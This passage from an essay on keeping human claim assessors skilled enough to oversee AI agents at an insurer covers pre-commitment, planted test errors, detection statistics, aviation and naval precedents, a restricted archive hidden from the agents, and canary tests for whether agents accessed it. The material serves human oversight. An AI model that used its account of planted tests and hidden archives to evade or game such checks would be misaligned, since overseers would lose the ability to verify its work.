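The organisations in this simulation bear the full cost of their errors and foresee the loss of skill, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. For the organisation with the best checker, keeping enough skill to catch half the errors in any outage would raise costs by about 15%. It might reasonably decide against this, but then it shouldn't describe its staff as a fallback.

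### Recording a view first

Mitchell and colleagues call it pre-commitment when a reviewer writes down her own decision on a claim before she sees the agent's. The agent's answer then can't influence her first judgment, and the company has a record of what she thought without its help.

Experiments support the first part. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a possibly misleading number either before or after reading background material, then estimated quantities. Their estimates covered about 51% of the distance from that number to the truth when the number came first, compared with 68% when it came afterwards. The experiment did not test advice from an AI system.

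People shift towards an AI's answer even after forming their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessments moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, and further under time pressure. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI may be right. But if the company keeps only the final answer, it can't tell how much of that answer came from the expert.

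The form should also let an assessor write that she can't tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An assessor who sees the agent's answer first may therefore never record the doubt that would have sent the claim to an investigator.

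Pre-commitment takes time, and staff may resent it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

### Other sources and other people

A first view isn't independent if the assessor has read only the agent's summary. She needs the original documents, and sometimes information from outside the company's systems, such as from a phone call to the garage. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A site visit avoids this problem but can take half a day, so the insurer can do it for only a few claims. A company can also keep the human's and the AI's judgments somewhat separate by giving the AI less information, as the Colorado child-protection agency did when it left new allegations out of its risk score.

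Rotation spreads skills across the team. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which should also reduce fatigue. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among several people, but their worked example from hiring showed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. One named person should therefore answer for each claim, even if several people know how to settle it. Both recommendations draw on earlier research about work and automation, and neither group tested its recommendation on people supervising AI agents.

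Assessors also have to find the arrangement tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers. The workshops were small and didn't measure whether happier reviewers catch more errors, but they suggest that assessors would welcome settling some claims themselves.

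### Planted errors

An organisation can plant mistakes to test whether reviewers still notice them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

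AI companies have planted errors to test their automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' output. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Planting errors in the transcripts would test how well reviewers catch them, but the results would probably overstate their usual performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

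Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so basic that AI models solved the test immediately. Making subtler errors meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would notice something missing. Likewise, the insurer's best test claim might be one that is missing a document it should have.

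The test also needs good claims, because an assessor who refuses everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good claims wrongly flagged).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a higher d′ means the person is better at telling good claims from bad. An assessor who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good claims has a d′ of 2.93. If she catches only 70% of errors, her d′ falls to 2.17. If she still catches 90% but wrongly flags 20% of good claims, it falls to 2.12. She has lost slightly more ability in the second case, although a test that counted only missed errors would show no change.

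### Pilots and sextants

Aviation regulators have spent more than a decade trying to keep pilots able to fly by hand. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way of knowing whether airlines had done so. The audit cites an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, and a 2010 study of manual flying. Pilots in that study needed a score of 4 to meet FAA standards, but their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. According to PBS, two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

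To maintain manual flying skills, US rules require only that airlines train pilots in certain manoeuvres. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists these, including recovery from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not legally binding, also encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. It advises against quotas of manual flying hours unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

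European policy is looser still. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, recommends manual flying practice but doesn't require it. The bulletin reports that some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

The US Navy let its skill in celestial navigation lapse and later restored part of it. According to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), its university training programme stopped teaching the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The Chief of Naval Operations later ordered the subject's return, in case satellite navigation failed or came under attack. The Navy also wrote it into its manual of officer competencies so that the requirement would last.

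The restored course gave students three hours of theory. Military Times (2015) pointed out that this would not make them skilled with a sextant, the instrument for measuring the height of stars above the horizon. In the 1990s the Academy had tested students on taking the measurements and working through as many as 20 figures for each one. Ocean Navigator complained that the new syllabus left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Some students practiced on summer sailing cruises. The rest had only an introduction to the subject, which would be a weak fallback on a ship that had lost its satellite signal.

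Manual flying has lasted better because the law sets a minimum, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and practice takes little extra effort, since pilots usually take off and land by hand anyway. The 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in San Francisco, whose crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow, helped prompt the audit. The Navy had an order from the top and a cheap course, but its account doesn't cite any ships lost for want of a sextant as a reason to do more.

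Practice is easy to arrange in office work, because an assessor who misjudges a copy of an old claim endangers nobody. But a bad payment is harder to notice than a crash, and no public investigator explains it. Gan and Gan also note that the EU's AI Act calls for competent overseers without specifying how to maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. An insurer would have to fill both gaps itself, by planting errors to build the kind of record that accident investigations provide, and by setting a written minimum of practice that a manager can't cancel in a busy month.

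### Keeping notes from the machine but not from people

Pilots and naval officers didn't keep their skill secret, and the midshipmen learned from a published textbook. An organisation that has a reason to keep some knowledge from its AI systems can still write it down for successors and auditors, much as the Internal Revenue Service does with its audit formula, as long as the systems can't access the document.

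The simplest form of this separation is a restricted archive, on paper or on a computer that the agents can't access. Its contents leak when people do what is convenient. A trainee might photograph a page or paste it into an AI assistant for a summary, or someone might read it aloud in a meeting that software is transcribing.

Contracts can cover material that has to stay on shared systems. An insurer could follow the example of the screen actors' 2023 agreement on digital replicas and promise its staff not to train AI on certain files, or get its AI supplier to promise this. A breach would be harder to spot than a replica on screen, because assessors can't see which documents went into a model. A ban on "training" might also leave the agents free to look up the files while they work, or to learn from corrections assessors make after reading them. The contract would have to name each of these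 uses, and it would bind only those who signed it.

Collective data rights would require the company to get the whole workforce's agreement before training on anyone's records. This would stop individual workers from undercutting one another, as collective ownership does in the bargaining model, but a former employee or an assessor at another insurer could still supply the same rules.

All these arrangements also leak information about an archived rule through the decisions it shapes. Separation therefore works best for material that never influences a real decision, such as the answers to planted errors.

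The company can test for leaks by planting false information, as map-makers have done to catch copiers. It could invent two garages, put only one on the archived list of dishonest garages, and submit otherwise identical test claims from both. If the agents repeatedly treated the listed garage with more suspicion, they probably had access to the list.

### A reserve for the insurer

Each of the twelve assessors would spend half a day a week settling claims without the agents. This would take a tenth of staff time, or 52 hours per person each quarter, slightly less than the 56 hours in the reactor rule, although that rule counts ordinary shifts. At ten minutes a claim, the team would settle 288 a week. Most would be real claims drawn at random, and investigators would look into those where the assessor and the agents disagreed, so the time would also help to check the agents. The rest would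 be unusual old cases, because the FAA warns in its guidance that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill.

Assessors would spend their remaining time checking the agents' decisions against the original documents. For one claim in five, the assessor would record her own decision before seeing the agents' decision.

The company could divide claims into four types, with three assessors specialising in each and three more rotating in from another type. If each person has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, as assumed earlier, the chance of losing everyone who knows a type within five years falls from 17% with three people to 3% with six. But each assessor gets half as much practice in her own speciality.

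The insurer has to recruit before an emergency because, as Gan and Gan point out, a promise to retrain people doesn't help with decisions made before the training takes effect. If recruits need two years, nobody is already in training, and 15% of assessors leave each year, the insurer can expect only about 8.7 of its present 12 (12 × 0.85²) to remain when the first recruits are ready. A reserve of twelve is therefore too small if the insurer needs ten assessors in an outage.

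To find out whether the practice is working, the insurer has to plant enough errors. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in the share that assessors catch from 90% to 70%. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is

n = [1.96 · √(2 · 0.8 · 0.2) + 0.84 · √(0.9 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.3)]² / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62.

With 62 errors per period, the test would detect a fall of that size four times out of five (80% power). If nothing had changed, it would wrongly show a change one time in twenty (the 5% level). Detecting a fall to 80% would take 199 errors per period.

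The insurer could plant 62 errors in the agents' decisions every six months, withdrawing each one before any money was paid, and another 62 in the unaided sessions. Comparing the share of errors that assessors catch in each setting would help identify the problem. If they still catch 90% when working alone but only 70% when reviewing the agents, they have kept the skill but are checking the agents' work less carefully. If they do worse in both, they have probably lost some skill and need more practice.

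This test can only measure the team as a whole, because each assessor would see only about ten planted errors in six months. If one assessor's detection rate fell from 90% to 30% while the others held steady, the team's average would still be 85%. A test that finds no significant fall also doesn't prove that skills are intact. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* rightly calls for evaluations that can distinguish evidence that any effect is too small to matter from results too uncertain to tell.

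The table estimates the time required, assuming that the team works 24,000 hours a year, that recording a first view takes two extra minutes, and that a good planted error takes two hours to make.

| Practice | Hours a year | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| **Half a day of unaided work a week** | 2,400 | 10% |
| **Recording a first view in one review out of five** | About 800 | 3% |
| **Making 248 planted errors** | About 500 | 2% |
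| **A monthly one-hour meeting to share cases between types** | 144 | Under 1% |
| **Total** | About 3,850 | 16% |

If an assessor costs $100,000 a year, this comes to about $192,000, or 8 cents for each of the 2.5 million claims the insurer settles each year. In the earlier example, keeping one very good rule from the agents cost $19 a claim.

Most of the assessors' rules would therefore go into the manual. The archive would hold the planted errors, their answers and the daily list of claims for review. It would hold a fraud rule only if someone could explain how the agents or fraudsters would get around it if they knew it. The company would reconsider each of these rules every year.

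Investigators from outside the team should make the planted errors and judge disputed claims, because assessors gain when the agents look bad. Managers shouldn't use the results to set pay. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a rotation or retraining.

### When to give it up

The insurer should stop paying for human checking when unaided assessors no longer catch errors that the agents and its other checks miss. Testing this requires errors that got past every automatic check, either planted ones or real ones that investigators found in randomly chosen claims.

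Assessors will catch a few of these errors by luck. If they wrongly flag 5% of good claims, flagging claims at random at that rate would catch about three of 62 errors. Catching only three in one half-year isn't conclusive, because the assessors' true catch rate could still be as high as 13%. They may be out of practice at a task that people can still do, so the company should first give them more practice and test them again. If they still do no better than chance, the checking reserve has failed.

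Checking may stop being worth its cost sooner. The twelve assessors cost $1.2 million a year, so to cover their salaries they would have to stop 240 bad payments of $5,000 each year, or one in every 575 of the roughly 138,000 claims they would read. But one discovery can be worth far more than $5,000 if it reveals a mistake the agents are making in thousands of other claims.

Whether to keep assessors as a fallback needs a separate decision, because those who can no longer improve on the agents may still be much better than nothing during an outage. Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can be small or even zero if an organisation has another adequate check, can safely delay its decisions, or can bring in outside experts in time. An insurer can often hold payments for a few days, but a hospital can't delay treating emergency patients. The insurer might also keep a second AI system from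 another supplier, but it should first run a drill with the main system switched off to check that the spare doesn't depend on the same data or network.

The reserve would be hard to rebuild because training takes two years, so the insurer should keep the archive and the old test claims after the last assessor has moved to other work. These records would help anyone who had to start again, although, as with Fogbank, they wouldn't replace the people.
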